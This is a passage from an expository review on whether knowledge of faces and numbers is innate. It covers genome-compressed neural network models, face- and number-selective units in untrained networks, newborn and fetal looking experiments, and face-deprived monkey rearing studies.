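Other researchers have replaced the genome network with rules that resemble the matching of surface molecules. In a simple example from *Constructing graphs from genetic encodings* (Barabási and Czégel, 2021), each neuron has a five-bit label, and one rule connects every neuron whose label begins with 101 to every neuron whose label begins with 110. There are four neurons of each kind, so the rule makes 16 connections. With twenty-bit labels, the same rule would connect two groups of 131,072 neurons and make about 17 billion connections.

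Barabási, Beynon and colleagues turned this idea into a network that can do a task. Each neuron expresses several genes in different amounts, and a table gives the effect of every pair of genes on a connection. The strength of the connection from neuron i to neuron j is

Wᵢⱼ = Σ Xᵢₐ Oₐᵦ Xⱼᵦ,

summed over all pairs of genes a and b. Xᵢₐ is the amount of gene a in neuron i, and Oₐᵦ is the table entry for the two genes. Instead of training a network and then compressing it, Barabási and colleagues adjusted only the gene amounts and the table, and rebuilt the network after every adjustment.

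When they set the gene amounts separately for every neuron, they barely reduced the number of adjustable values. To match the simple digit network's 93% score, they needed nine genes and 90% as many adjustable values as training it directly. They reduced the number far more by making gene activity depend on position, as it often does in an embryo. Each gene was most active at one point and less active farther away, so three values described its activity across an entire layer. With these gradients, a larger digit network with about 150 adjustable values, a roughly 4,000-fold compression, scored above 80% before training.

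Barabási and colleagues also tried a non-biological compression method that combined fixed random patterns of connections. In the larger network, it did about as well as the gene gradients. The huge ratio therefore reflects how easy digit recognition is more than any special power of developmental rules. On the colour photographs, a gradient-based network scored only about 52%, and a standard network with the same number of adjustable values scored 51%.

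Gradients may still help with learning something new. In *Complex Computation from Developmental Priors* (2021), an earlier version of the work, Barabási and Beynon trained networks on images of clothing, froze the first layer of connections and then trained the rest on digits. Ordinary networks scored below 70%, and gradient-based ones scored 80–90%. Gradient-based networks that had never trained on clothing fell in between, so part of the benefit came from neighbouring neurons having similar connections.

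In the 2023 experiments, Barabási and colleagues also selected rules by how well the resulting network learned, rather than by its score before training. The network had to tell apart five unfamiliar written characters after one example of each and two training steps. With 25-fold compression it scored 89.3%, compared with 89.5% for an uncompressed network whose starting connections had been optimised for the same purpose. At 1,000-fold compression it scored 83.2%. A small genome can therefore encode a good starting point for learning as well as a finished skill.

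Lachi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*, added the randomness of real brain growth to a model from Zador's laboratory. They divided neurons into types. For each pair of types, the genome stores the average and spread of connection strengths, and development draws each connection at random from that distribution. The original model did better on digits and photographs at low compression, but the random version did better at high compression.

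Control of a moving body was harder. Even without compression, with as many cell types as neurons in a layer, networks controlling a simulated four-legged "ant" earned about 75% of the reward of an ordinary trained network, and those controlling the cheetah about 45%. Performance dropped sharply at around 16 types. However, the randomness had one clear advantage: it produced variety, which makes it more likely that some offspring survive in a changing environment. When Lachi and colleagues drew 100 networks from one genome and gave the ant longer legs, some of the networks coped much better than others.

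The 2026 paper *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* adds another feature of evolution, copying parts that already work. The researchers trained a module of 20 to 80 neurons on a short memory task, then added copies of it to handle longer sequences. A small genome network generated the links from each module to the next. In one task, the network had to output whether the most recent digits in a stream of ones and zeros contained an odd or even number of ones.

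Training the links directly required more adjustable values for every added module, whereas the genome network stayed almost the same size. Networks with small modules also withstood random damage better when the genome network had generated their links. But these networks do not work from the start, because the connections that read out the answer still have to be trained. The experiments also relied on gradient descent, and some genome networks were slow to start learning, depending on their random initial values.

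### Face cells in a network with random connections

All these models put information about a task into the initial wiring. Other experiments tested what a network can do without that information. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave random connection strengths to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. They removed its final layers, which assign images to categories, and examined the last of the five layers that analyse the image.

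Baek and colleagues showed the network faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. They counted a unit, or artificial neuron, as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to every other category. On average, 250 of the 43,264 units met this test. The significance threshold was one in a thousand, so chance alone would produce no more than about 43. By their measure, these units were about as selective as face cells in monkeys.

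Several controls suggest that the units responded to more than a patch of skin or an eye. They responded less to faces whose parts were scrambled, and less to images that kept the texture of a face but not its arrangement. They also preferred faces in three other sets of images that had not been used to select the units. *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks* (Song, Baek and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the experiment, shuffled existing connection strengths. Baek and colleagues drew new ones at random, and varying their spread from 5% to 200% of the usual value made little difference.

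The likely explanation applies to other objects as well as faces. A unit several layers deep combines many random filters, so it responds best to some arbitrary arrangement of light and dark. Among thousands of units, a few will by chance respond best to an arrangement that most faces share. Almost no face-selective units appeared in the first two layers, where each unit combines too little of the image. Baek and colleagues tested 1,000 object categories and found selective units for 39, including a flower called the gazania. Categories whose images produced similar responses in the network tended to have more of these units, and many of these categories had simple shapes.

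Training the network to classify images increased the face units' selectivity when faces were one of the categories. Selectivity weakened when the training images had no recognisable faces, and also when they contained faces but the network had no category for them. Exposure to faces alone therefore did not preserve the initial selectivity in this model.

### Number cells, and a dispute about how to count them

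Similar claims about number have met stronger criticism. In 2019 Nasr and colleagues reported that 9.6% of the units in one layer of a network trained to recognise objects were tuned to the number of dots in an image. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the analysis on a network with random connections and found that 12.8% of units were tuned to number. They considered this result absurd and took it as evidence that the analysis was faulty. A year later Gwangsu Kim and colleagues presented number-selective units in an untrained network as a discovery, and argued that innate abilities can arise from the statistics of layered wiring alone.

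Zhang and Wu blamed the small number of test images, which in the study by Nasr and colleagues was seven for each combination of number and dot style. With twenty images per combination, the share of number-selective units in the trained network fell to about 2%, and with eighty it fell to zero. The share also fell steeply in the untrained network.

This result suggests that no unit in these networks responds purely to number, but the units may still carry some information about it. To qualify, a unit had to respond to number and show no detectable effect of dot style. More images can reveal smaller effects of style, so a unit that depends mostly on number but slightly on dot size will eventually fail the test.

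Untrained units also differ from real neurons. Nasr and Nieder (2021), in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, found that most of them responded most strongly to numbers near one end of the range or the other. These units may simply respond more, or less, as dots are added. Neurons in animals cover the middle of the range more evenly.

A better test is whether the units together contain enough information to compare two numbers. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, trained a simple classifier to use the units' responses to choose the image with more dots. It was right almost as often with an untrained network (84.5%) as with one trained on photographs (85.4%).

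Training helped when the number of white dots conflicted with their proportion. Cho and colleagues tested whether networks could pick which of two images of black and white dots had the higher proportion of white ones. In these pairs, that image had fewer white dots in total. The untrained network scored 49.9%, no better than guessing, and the trained network scored 60.6%. Young children also do badly when count and proportion conflict, and improve as they grow older.

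In twelve network designs, learning to classify photographs made the responses to number and to proportion more distinct. Training without category labels and training on structured artificial images had similar effects. General visual experience can therefore improve a sense of number without training specifically on number.

Training a network on number does not guarantee that it will learn a general concept of number either. Zhang and Wu's network learned to name the number of dots with 95.6% accuracy, but fell to 64.2% when the dots varied 50% more in size. It remained accurate only up to about four dots. Kajić and Nematzadeh (2023), in *Evaluating Visual Number Discrimination in Deep Neural Networks*, found that networks designed for vision were the best at telling larger quantities from smaller ones, but even the strongest failed when test images differed from training images.

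### Does selectivity without training count as knowledge?

Face units in an untrained network are innate in the sense that they need no experience of faces, but they are harder to call knowledge because nothing in the network uses them. To detect faces, Baek and colleagues had to train a classifier on the units' responses to labelled images. The classifier also worked when it used only units selective for hands, horns, flowers and chairs, so those units carried information about faces too.

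The genome could not easily supply this missing step. Each random network has its face units in different places, so an inherited instruction to use signals from particular units would work in one brain and fail in the next. The digit network of Shuvaev and colleagues has something much closer to a finished skill, because its output neurons already have the right connections and it can name a digit without further training.

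Random selectivity could still make learning easier. A subcortical detector like the one Johnson and Morton proposed could signal when a face was present, and the cortex could learn which of its cells to rely on. Zorzi and Testolin (2018) take a similar view of number in *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense*, arguing that simple innate constraints and general learning produce an ability that the genome does not specify in detail. Baek and colleagues add that genes may be needed to build even random wiring, and to make face cells gather in the same regions in every brain. Their network repeats each filter across the whole image, which real neurons do not do.

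After these experiments, finding a few face-selective cells in an animal that has never seen a face is not enough to show that it has an innate face detector, since a layered network with random connections also has face-selective units. Finding many such cells in the same place in every animal would be more convincing. So would a behavioural response, because a newborn that turns towards a face must already have some connection between what it sees and how it moves.

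## What newborns do in the first hours and days

Newborns cannot reach accurately or follow instructions, so researchers measure the few things babies can control: where they look, how far they turn their heads and how they suck. Newborns also see poorly. As Morton and Johnson (1991) explain in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, they see almost no detail finer than two pairs of light and dark stripes per degree of visual angle (a degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length). Even at one month, a baby can make out little more of a face than the hairline and some darker areas around the eyes and mouth.

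### How to ask a newborn a question

The simplest method is preferential looking. The baby sees two pictures side by side, and observers time how long it looks at each without knowing which is which. If the baby looks longer at one, it can tell the two apart, but the result doesn't show which feature attracted it. If it looks equally at both, it may still see the difference and find them equally interesting.

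In a tracking test, the experimenter moves a picture slowly to one side and measures how far the baby's eyes and head follow. Newborns can't follow it smoothly. The picture drifts about 10 degrees before their eyes jump to it, so the test really measures how readily they turn towards something at the edge of their vision.

Habituation can show that babies notice a difference between two things even when they prefer neither. The experimenter shows one thing until the baby loses interest, then shows something new. If the baby starts looking again, it noticed the change. But babies sometimes look longer at what is familiar, so a researcher who counts a difference in either direction as a success has two chances of finding one.

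To test how newborns respond to sounds, researchers often give them a pacifier with a pressure sensor and let them turn on a recording by sucking in a certain way. This can show which of two voices a baby prefers, but only if the baby learns within minutes how its sucking controls the sound.

With all these methods, researchers have to exclude many babies because they cry or fall asleep. For one experiment in *Newborns' Preference for Faces* (2002), Turati, Simion and colleagues recruited 26 newborns and could use the results of 16. Most newborn studies are about this small.

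### Faces in the first hour

*Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants* (Goren, Sarty and Wu, 1975) reports the best-known newborn experiment, which tested 40 babies with a median age of nine minutes. They followed a moving drawing of a face further than two scrambled versions or a blank head shape. The babies had seen almost no complete faces, because the delivery staff and experimenters wore masks.

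Psychologists largely ignored this result for more than a decade. Other studies had found no preference for faces at one month, and it was hard to see why an innate preference would disappear and then return at two months.

Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues repeated the experiment with 24 newborns, who were on average 37 minutes old (*Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*, 1991). Each baby lay on the experimenter's lap under a large protractor. The experimenter shuffled the pictures and saw only their blank backs. On average, the babies' eyes followed the face for 48 degrees, a scrambled face for 40 and a blank head shape for 21. Scrambled features thus added 19 degrees to the blank shape, and arranging them correctly added another 8.

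A second experiment with 41 newborns compared a detailed drawing of a face to three dark squares placed where the eyes and mouth would be. The babies' eyes followed the detailed face further than a scrambled face or the three squares upside down. The upright squares did not differ reliably from any of the other pictures, so this experiment did not show that three squares are enough to attract newborns' attention. Better evidence came later. In 1999, for example, Catherine Mondloch and colleagues found that newborns looked longer at the upright squares than at the inverted ones.

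If the babies had learned about faces within their first hour, older newborns should show a stronger preference. Morton and Johnson found no sign of this among the 41 babies, and among 20 babies in their second day, the preference was weaker in the older ones.

### Why Morton and Johnson proposed two mechanisms

To find out why the preference seemed to disappear, Johnson and Morton's group gave older babies two tests. In one, the baby looked at a single still picture for as long as it liked. In the other, the baby sat in a slowly rotating chair and had to keep turning its head to see the picture.

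| Age | Turning to keep a picture in view | Looking at a single still picture |
|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | Face followed furthest | No preference |
| 10 weeks | No preference | Face looked at longest |
| 19 weeks | No preference | Face looked at least |

Morton and Johnson concluded that the two tests measured different mechanisms. Five-week-olds preferred the face in the turning test but not when looking at still pictures, which a single mechanism that fades after birth and later recovers would not explain. The turning test could not simply be more sensitive, because ten-week-olds showed a preference only when looking at still pictures.

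CONSPEC, the mechanism present at birth, responds to things at the edge of the baby's vision. It only has to pick out a parent from the other things a baby commonly sees, so it doesn't have to be specific to humans. Morton and Johnson thought that even two circles side by side might be enough. They placed CONSPEC in subcortical structures such as the superior colliculus.

CONLEARN (spelled "CONLERN" in the paper) learns from the faces that CONSPEC brings into view, and may be an ordinary learning system in the cortex. In the second or third month, the cortex takes control of looking and suppresses CONSPEC, so the preference no longer appears in the turning test. By five months, babies know faces well enough to find a still drawing dull. When the experimenters made the features move, five-month-olds again looked longest at the face.

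Morton and Johnson left open how the two mechanisms interact. CONSPEC might only direct the newborn's gaze, or it might also send the cortex a signal to learn whenever a face appears.

The theory fits the results well, but the evidence for its timing comes from small groups. In the five-week-old group, 21 babies aged 23 to 30 days followed the face further than two of the three other pictures, while 17 babies aged 34 to 43 days showed no preference. Finding no preference in 17 babies is weak evidence that a mechanism has switched off. *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years* reports that most studies with still pictures find no preference for faces between one and three months, but notes that young babies' changing alertness could hide one. The later preference is much better established. *How infants direct their gaze to faces in the presence of other objects* (2025)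 tested 1,585 babies and found that four-month-olds already looked more at faces than at anything else on the screen, and that this preference grew until six months.

### Is it the face, or something faces have?

Newborns might prefer faces only because faces have large, high-contrast features that they can see despite their poor eyesight. Any picture can be built by adding together striped patterns of different widths. The strength of each set of stripes determines how visible the picture is to a newborn, and the alignment of the stripes determines what the picture shows. To test the explanation, Kleiner in 1987 showed 48 newborns, on average less than two days old, a drawing of a face, a lattice, and two hybrids that combined the stripe strengths of one with the alignment of the other.

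Visibility explained most of the results, but not all of them. The babies preferred the hybrid with the face's stripe strengths, which did not look like a face, to the one with the face's alignment. But when both pictures had the face's stripe strengths and only one looked like a face, they spent 69% of their looking time on the face. Visibility can also outweigh resemblance to a face, since Morton and Johnson found that newborns turned far more readily to a checkerboard designed to suit their eyesight than to a drawn face.

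A more serious rival explanation is that newborns prefer patterns with more in the upper half. Turati and colleagues tested this with three black squares inside a white head shape. In their first experiment, neither arrangement looked like a face, but one had two squares at the top and the other had two at the bottom. The 16 newborns, one to three days old, looked at the top-heavy pattern for an average of 54 seconds and at the other for 38. Thirteen looked longer at the top-heavy pattern.

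Another 15 newborns showed no clear preference between a face-like arrangement and a top-heavy one that was not face-like. In a third experiment, babies preferred a head shape with three squares in its upper part, not arranged like a face, to one with a face-like triangle in its lower part. Turati and colleagues concluded that top-heaviness was crucial, rather than the arrangement of a face.

The second experiment had only 15 babies, so it could easily have missed a modest preference. The third is stronger, but a face pushed into the bottom of a head is no longer arranged like a real face, so a face detector might not respond to it. More convincing evidence comes from photographs. Simion and Di Giorgio (2015), in *Face perception and processing in early infancy*, report that newborns preferred a scrambled face with more features at the top to an intact face. They also describe a second general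 preference, for patterns with more elements in the wider part of the outline, as in a face.

A preference for top-heavy patterns does not easily explain why light and dark matter. Teresa Farroni and colleagues (2005) found that newborns no longer preferred an upright face-like pattern when its blobs were light on a dark background, or an upright photograph of a face when the face was lit from below. These pictures were still top-heavy, but they lacked the dark eyes and mouth of a face in daylight. Simion and Di Giorgio reply that reversing light and dark may make any pattern harder for a newborn to see, and that nobody had checked this with other objects.

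Adults have a similar bias. Stein, Peelen and Sterzer (2011), in *Adults' Awareness of Faces Follows Newborns' Looking Preferences*, showed adults a face in one eye and flashing patterns in the other, which at first kept the face out of awareness. Participants became aware of upright faces sooner than inverted ones, and this advantage shrank sharply when the experimenters reversed the contrast or lit the faces from below. Either part of the newborn mechanism survives into adulthood, or years of looking at faces produce a similar one.

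Kobylkov and Vallortigara argue that no single visual preference explains all the findings. Besides top-heaviness, the symmetry of the features, the shape of the head and the direction of contrast also seem to matter. A set of general preferences could pick out faces much as a face detector would, if faces are the only common things that satisfy them all. Such a set might also be easier for the genome to build. A preference for the upper half of a pattern could come from greater sensitivity in one part of the visual field, which Simion and Di Giorgio link to the superior colliculus. Growth rules could produce that sensitivity without connecting particular cells into a face template.

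Newborns' preference for faces is broad. Simion and Di Giorgio report that newborns show no preference between human and monkey faces matched for contrast and detail, but three-month-olds prefer the human ones. By three months, babies also prefer a real face to a scrambled, top-heavy one.

Slater (2002), in *Visual perception in the newborn infant*, thinks that newborns start with a much more detailed representation of the face, partly because they look longer at faces that adults find attractive. An earlier experiment by Slater (2000) showed that this preference relies on the features inside the face, not just its outline. But newborns learn individual faces very quickly, so a baby tested after a day or two could have learned some of this detail from the people around it.

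### Faces projected into the womb

Babies tested before birth have had no chance to see a face. Reid, Dunn and colleagues (2017), in *The Human Fetus Preferentially Engages with Face-like Visual Stimuli*, used ultrasound to watch 39 fetuses in the last third of pregnancy while shining three red dots through the mother's abdomen. They moved the dots sideways for five seconds at a time, five times with two dots above one, as in a face, and five times upside down. The fetuses turned their heads towards the face-like pattern in only about one in five attempts, but this was more than twice as often as they turned towards the inverted one.

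*Methodological problems in a study of fetal visual perception* (Scheel, Ritchie and colleagues, 2018) described three substantial problems with the study's method and analysis. In *Visual Face-preference in the Human Fetus*, the blogger Neuroskeptic objected that the person moving the light knew which pattern it showed. Reid and colleagues had already corrected the averages in their paper because of an error in a table, but the correction did not change their conclusion. In *Response to Scheel et al* (2018), they defended their choices and said the best test would be for another laboratory to repeat the experiment.

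It is doubtful that the fetuses could see the pattern. By Reid and colleagues' formula, 30 millimetres of tissue spreads each dot into a patch about 12 millimetres wide. A later copy of their device had dots 15 millimetres apart, so the patches would merge once the tissue was thicker than about 37 millimetres. The formula also underestimates the blur, because it uses the average angle at which light is deflected when it scatters once, and light crossing several centimetres of tissue scatters many times.

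In *At First Sight*, Ronga, Poles and colleagues (2025) used that copy to repeat the test in another laboratory, recording movements of the eye's lens instead of head turns. In 17 fetuses at 37 weeks, the lens moved in 66% of trials with the face-like pattern and 52% with the inverted one. They found a similar difference when they compared groups at 26, 31 and 37 weeks, but each group had only eight or nine fetuses. At the two younger ages, they had to exclude more than half of the fetuses they recruited.

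The doctors who scored the scans did not know which pattern each fetus had seen, but they counted movements in any direction, so the result doesn't show that the fetuses looked towards the light. The tissue was up to 68 millimetres thick, which made the blurring worse. The person holding the light could also see its orientation, although they did not know the purpose of the study.

Neither experiment separates faces from top-heavy patterns. Reissland, Wood and colleagues (2020) compared face-like patterns that had more lights at the top with ones that had more at the bottom. The nine fetuses they tested turned their heads about equally often to both, and less often to a pattern that was not face-like. The sample is too small to do more than justify a larger study, and the newborn experiments remain much better evidence.

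A preference for faces before birth would not need a ready-made template either. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* cites computer simulations in which patterns generated inside the nervous system influence a newborn's bias towards faces. The spontaneous activity that helps wire the visual system could thus prepare it for faces without light from outside.

### Number, objects and movement

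Véronique Izard and colleagues (2009) played sequences of either 4 or 12 syllables to babies who were about two days old, then showed them pictures of 4 or 12 shapes. The babies looked longer at the picture whose number matched what they had heard. The same happened with 6 and 18, but not reliably with 4 and 8. Since the sounds and pictures had no obvious sensory feature in common, the researchers concluded that newborns represent approximate number in an abstract form.

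The babies may instead have a general sense of more and less. Maria Dolores de Hevia and colleagues (2014) found that newborns who heard a sequence grow longer or more numerous expected a line to grow longer too. Either way, the ability is coarse. Newborns seem to need a ratio of about three to one, whereas six-month-olds can distinguish numbers in a ratio of two to one, and nine-month-olds in a ratio of three to two.

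Newborns respond less consistently to objects. In 1983 Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod moving back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. Once the babies had lost interest, they looked longer at two separate pieces than at a complete rod, which suggests they had seen the hidden rod as one object. In 1990 Slater and colleagues found that newborns looked longer at the complete rod, as if they had seen two pieces. But when Eloisa Valenza and colleagues (2006) made the rod jump between positions instead of gliding, newborns seemed to see it as whole. The newborns in the 1990 test may therefore have failed to see a whole rod because they perceived its motion poorly.

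Newborns also respond to the way animals move. Simion, Regolin and Bulf (2008) attached points of light to the joints of a walking hen and showed two-day-olds only the moving points. The babies preferred these to randomly moving points, and the upright hen to an upside-down one. The babies had presumably never seen a hen, so they can't have learned this particular pattern. Newborns' preference for speech is about as broad as their preference for faces. Athena Vouloumanos and colleagues (2010) found that newborns listened as readily to monkey calls as to human speech, while three-month-olds preferred speech.

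### What depends on older babies

Much of the evidence for Spelke's theory of core knowledge comes from babies who are several months old. Karen Wynn tested simple arithmetic in five-month-olds and found that they looked longer when one doll plus another seemed to make only one. Renée Baillargeon found that some babies of three and a half months looked longer when a screen seemed to pass through a solid box. By four months, a baby who is awake for eight hours a day has had nearly a thousand hours of experience. These experiments show that the abilities develop early and without instruction, but they can't show that the abilities develop without experience of objects.

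Some findings have also failed in larger tests. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with eyes struggling to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds then reached for the helper, which many people took as a sign of an innate moral sense. Thirty-seven laboratories later tested the same preference in a joint replication, ManyBabies 4, with 567 babies between five and a half and ten and a half months old. Only 49% chose the helper, about what chance would produce. These babies watched the events on a screen instead of a live puppet show, which may have made the events harder to follow. But a robust preference should still have been detectable in a sample that large.

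Imitation is a more direct test of newborn abilities. Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported in 1977 that babies aged 12 to 21 days copied adults who stuck out their tongues, opened their mouths or pushed out their lips. They later reported imitation in newborns, the youngest of them 42 minutes old. If this is right, a baby can match a face it sees to its own face, which it has never seen. Morton and Johnson used newborn imitation as supporting evidence for CONSPEC.

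Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) tested 106 babies for imitation at one, three, six and nine weeks, showing them nine gestures and two moving objects. The babies were no more likely to make a gesture after seeing it than after seeing the alternatives. They did stick out their tongues more after seeing a tongue than after some of the other displays, but not all. Earlier studies had usually compared only two or three gestures, so a baby that sticks out its tongue at anything interesting could have seemed to be imitating.

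Meltzoff and colleagues replied in 2018 that the tests had been too short and poorly suited to newborns, and that a different analysis of the same data showed newborns imitating tongue protrusion. A 2021 meta-analysis by Jacqueline Davis and colleagues found a positive effect across the published studies, but its size depended on which research group had done the work. The evidence is therefore too uncertain to establish that newborns imitate, particularly for gestures other than tongue protrusion.

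### Learning before birth

Anthony DeCasper had shown that newborns prefer their mother's voice. In 1986 he and Melanie Spence tested learning in the womb more directly by asking pregnant women to read the same story aloud twice a day for the last six weeks of pregnancy. After birth, the babies changed their sucking to hear that story rather than a new one, even when another woman read it. They had learned something about the sound of the passage as well as the voice.

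The womb muffles high frequencies, so the rhythm and melody of speech reach the fetus better than most consonants do. Christine Moon and colleagues (1993) found that two-day-olds already preferred their mother's language, whether English or Spanish, and sucked longer to hear it. What babies hear in the womb may also affect how they cry. Birgit Mampe and colleagues (2009) recorded 30 French and 30 German newborns and found that French cries tended to rise in pitch and German cries to fall, like the typical melodies of the two languages.

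Newborns have some sensitivity to rhythm even in unfamiliar languages. Thierry Nazzi and colleagues (1998) found that French newborns could tell English from Japanese, even in recordings filtered to leave mainly the rhythm and melody. They could not tell English from Dutch, which has a similar rhythm. The babies had most likely heard none of these languages in the womb. A general ability to hear rhythm could be innate, while the preference for one language is learned.

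What a baby learns in the womb may also help it to learn faces. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* describes a series of studies in which newborns preferred their mother's face to a stranger's only if they had heard her speak since birth. Her voice, familiar from the womb, may have directed their attention to her face. This early recognition is also easily disrupted. Olivier Pascalis and colleagues (1995) found that four-day-olds no longer preferred their mother when she and the stranger both wore headscarves, so they had probably relied on her hairline.

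Rob Jenkins and colleagues (2018) estimated that an adult knows about 5,000 faces. Adults can usually recognise these faces despite a new haircut or an unfamiliar angle. A newborn knows none of the tens of thousands of words that an adult knows.

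## Animals reared without seeing faces or snakes

Even a baby tested minutes after birth has already had its eyes open, and hiding faces from a child for months would be unethical. With animals, researchers can run controlled-rearing experiments, in which they withhold one kind of experience from birth or hatching, keep the rest of the animal's life as normal as possible, and test whether an ability develops anyway.

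If an animal reared without a certain experience still develops the ability being tested, it did not need that experience to do so. This conclusion depends on how complete the deprivation was. A monkey that has never seen a face has still felt its own, and it can see that a masked carer has a head on top of a body.

A missing ability is harder to interpret, because the animal may never have had it or may have had it at birth and lost it through disuse. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed that disuse can disable a working circuit. In very young kittens that had seen nothing, many cells in the visual cortex already responded to both eyes. When Hubel and Wiesel kept one eye closed for the first two or three months, hardly any cells responded to that eye afterwards. Anyone who examined only the older kittens might have wrongly concluded that the connections had never formed.

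### A preference for faces at first sight

In *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, Sugita (2008) raised ten infant Japanese macaques for 6 to 24 months with carers who wore masks, in otherwise complex surroundings. Sugita then showed them photographs of faces beside photographs of other things they had never seen, such as cars and houses. On average, the monkeys looked longer at the faces.

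The preference covered both human and monkey faces. According to *Seeing two faces together* (Méary, Li and colleagues, 2014), the deprived monkeys looked equally at the two, while normally reared adults preferred monkey faces.

Sugita also used habituation to test whether the monkeys could tell faces apart, pairing a face they had seen repeatedly with a new one. The deprived monkeys distinguished both human and monkey faces, whereas normally reared monkeys distinguished only monkey faces.

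Next, each deprived monkey spent at least two hours a day for a month with either unmasked people or other monkeys. Afterwards it preferred the kind of face it had seen and could no longer tell apart faces of the other kind. This narrowing was hard to reverse. *The Cognitive and Neural Development of Face Recognition in Humans* (McKone, Crookes and Kanwisher, 2008) reports that monkeys exposed to people first still failed to tell monkey faces apart after sharing a cage with ten other monkeys for 11 months.

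McKone and colleagues consider this the most compelling evidence that primates are born with a representation of faces detailed enough to tell individuals apart. They emphasize the monkeys' ability to notice small changes in the spacing of facial features, something adults do much better with upright faces than with inverted ones. But noticing a difference between two photographs may require only good general vision. The monkeys' preference for faces over objects is better evidence for something specific to faces.

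### Monkeys without face patches

Margaret Livingstone's laboratory at Harvard used a similar method and got a very different result. Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, raised three rhesus macaques whose carers wore welders' masks. The macaques lived behind a curtain in a room with other monkeys, which they could hear and smell. They had toys and furry surrogate mothers that moved when the macaques moved, and staff played with them several times a day. Four normally reared monkeys served as controls.

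Arcaro and colleagues scanned the monkeys' brains with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses changes in blood supply to show where neurons are active. By about 200 days of age, the control monkeys had four or five face patches, areas that respond more to faces than to objects, along a groove in the temporal lobe. In the deprived monkeys, such areas were weak and scattered, or missing.

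These few responses also changed from one session to the next. When Arcaro and colleagues excluded the areas that responded to objects, the pattern of face responses correlated strongly between sessions in the controls (0.72) but not in the deprived monkeys (0.02). The deprived monkeys' responses to hands were much more consistent (0.65).

The deprived monkeys had seen plenty of hands, both their own and the gloved hands of staff, and they had strong hand patches in roughly the usual place. They also had patches for bodies and scenes. Arcaro and colleagues found that the retinotopic maps of two deprived monkeys resembled those of two control monkeys about as closely as maps from different control monkeys resembled each other. The deprivation therefore affected one category, faces, and left the general layout intact.

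The researchers also tracked where the monkeys looked in 19 pictures that showed both faces and hands. All four controls looked more at faces than at hands, while all three deprived monkeys looked more at hands. The controls' interest in faces appeared very early, well before their face patches developed.

Three animals is a small group, and the researchers knew which monkeys had been deprived. But the difference appeared in every animal and in repeated scans. Inattention is unlikely to explain the difference, because faces and hands produced similar activity in the primary visual cortex, and the two groups did not differ there.

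### How a map could turn into face patches

These results fit Arcaro and Livingstone's view that face patches develop from the retinotopic map. They think a young monkey learns to look straight at faces because faces are rewarding. In their account, the resulting activity at the centre of the map strengthens connections that respond to faces, and neighbouring cells with similar responses form a patch. A monkey that had never seen a face would lack the visual input needed for this process.

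The same process could produce regions for things that no ancestor saw. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (Arcaro and Livingstone, 2024) cites evidence that young monkeys that learned to tell human symbols apart developed regions for them in consistent places. People who played a lot of Pokémon as children have regions that respond to its characters. These regions cannot have evolved specifically for symbols or Pokémon, so a consistent location does not show that a region's function is innate.

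Kobylkov and Vallortigara asked why cells at the centre of the map would prefer curves unless evolution had adapted them to faces. Arcaro and Livingstone answer that many visual neurons respond less to a line when it extends beyond a certain length. Neurons near the centre of gaze cover smaller areas, so they respond best to shorter lines, and therefore respond better to tight curves than to long straight edges. These cells help an animal find the outlines and corners of any object. The preference for curves could therefore come from a general way of seeing shapes that happens to help with seeing faces.

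This answers the objection about curves, but the account must still explain why infants look at faces in the first place. Arcaro and colleagues suggest that movement, contrast and the rewards of contact with a carer are enough to make them look. Sugita's monkeys had not received such rewards from any face they could see, yet they preferred faces.

### Why the monkeys may have behaved differently

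| | Sugita | Arcaro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Japanese macaque | Rhesus macaque |
| Face-deprived monkeys | 10 | 3 |
| Age when first tested with faces | 6–24 months | From 3 months (gaze) and 5–7 months (scans) |
| What the faces competed with for attention | Unfamiliar objects | Hands, which the monkeys saw every day |
| Where the deprived monkeys looked | More at faces | More at hands |
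| Brain scans | None | No normal face patches |

The brain scans do not contradict Sugita, who measured only behaviour. A monkey could turn towards faces without having face patches, for example if the preference comes from a detector outside the cortex. Kobylkov and Vallortigara favour this explanation. They point out that the control monkeys looked at faces before they had face patches, which fits a separate mechanism guiding their gaze. The Transmitter's *Newly found circuit through visual cortex powers first look at faces* reports that neurons in the macaque superior colliculus, which lies outside the cortex, respond to faces within 40 milliseconds, although the circuit it describes runs through the cortex.

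The scans could also have missed face-selective neurons. fMRI averages over large numbers of neurons, so a few face-selective ones scattered among others would not show up as a patch. Arcaro and Livingstone cite recordings of face-selective neurons in monkeys less than six weeks old, months before patches appear in scans, and suggest that these neurons may respond to simple shapes found in faces.

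The real conflict is over where the monkeys looked. Arcaro and colleagues argue that Sugita's results are weaker than they seem. The deprived monkeys looked at faces more than at objects on average, but the difference was statistically significant only in the control monkeys. The ability to tell faces apart was also statistically significant only in the controls. If so, the experiment is poor evidence for an innate preference. It is also poor evidence against one, because a real preference can easily miss significance in a group of ten.

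The two tests also compared faces with different things. Sugita paired faces with objects the monkeys had never seen, while the Harvard pictures showed faces alongside hands, which the monkeys had seen all their lives during feeding and play. A weak innate preference for faces might therefore show up in Sugita's test but not in the Harvard one.

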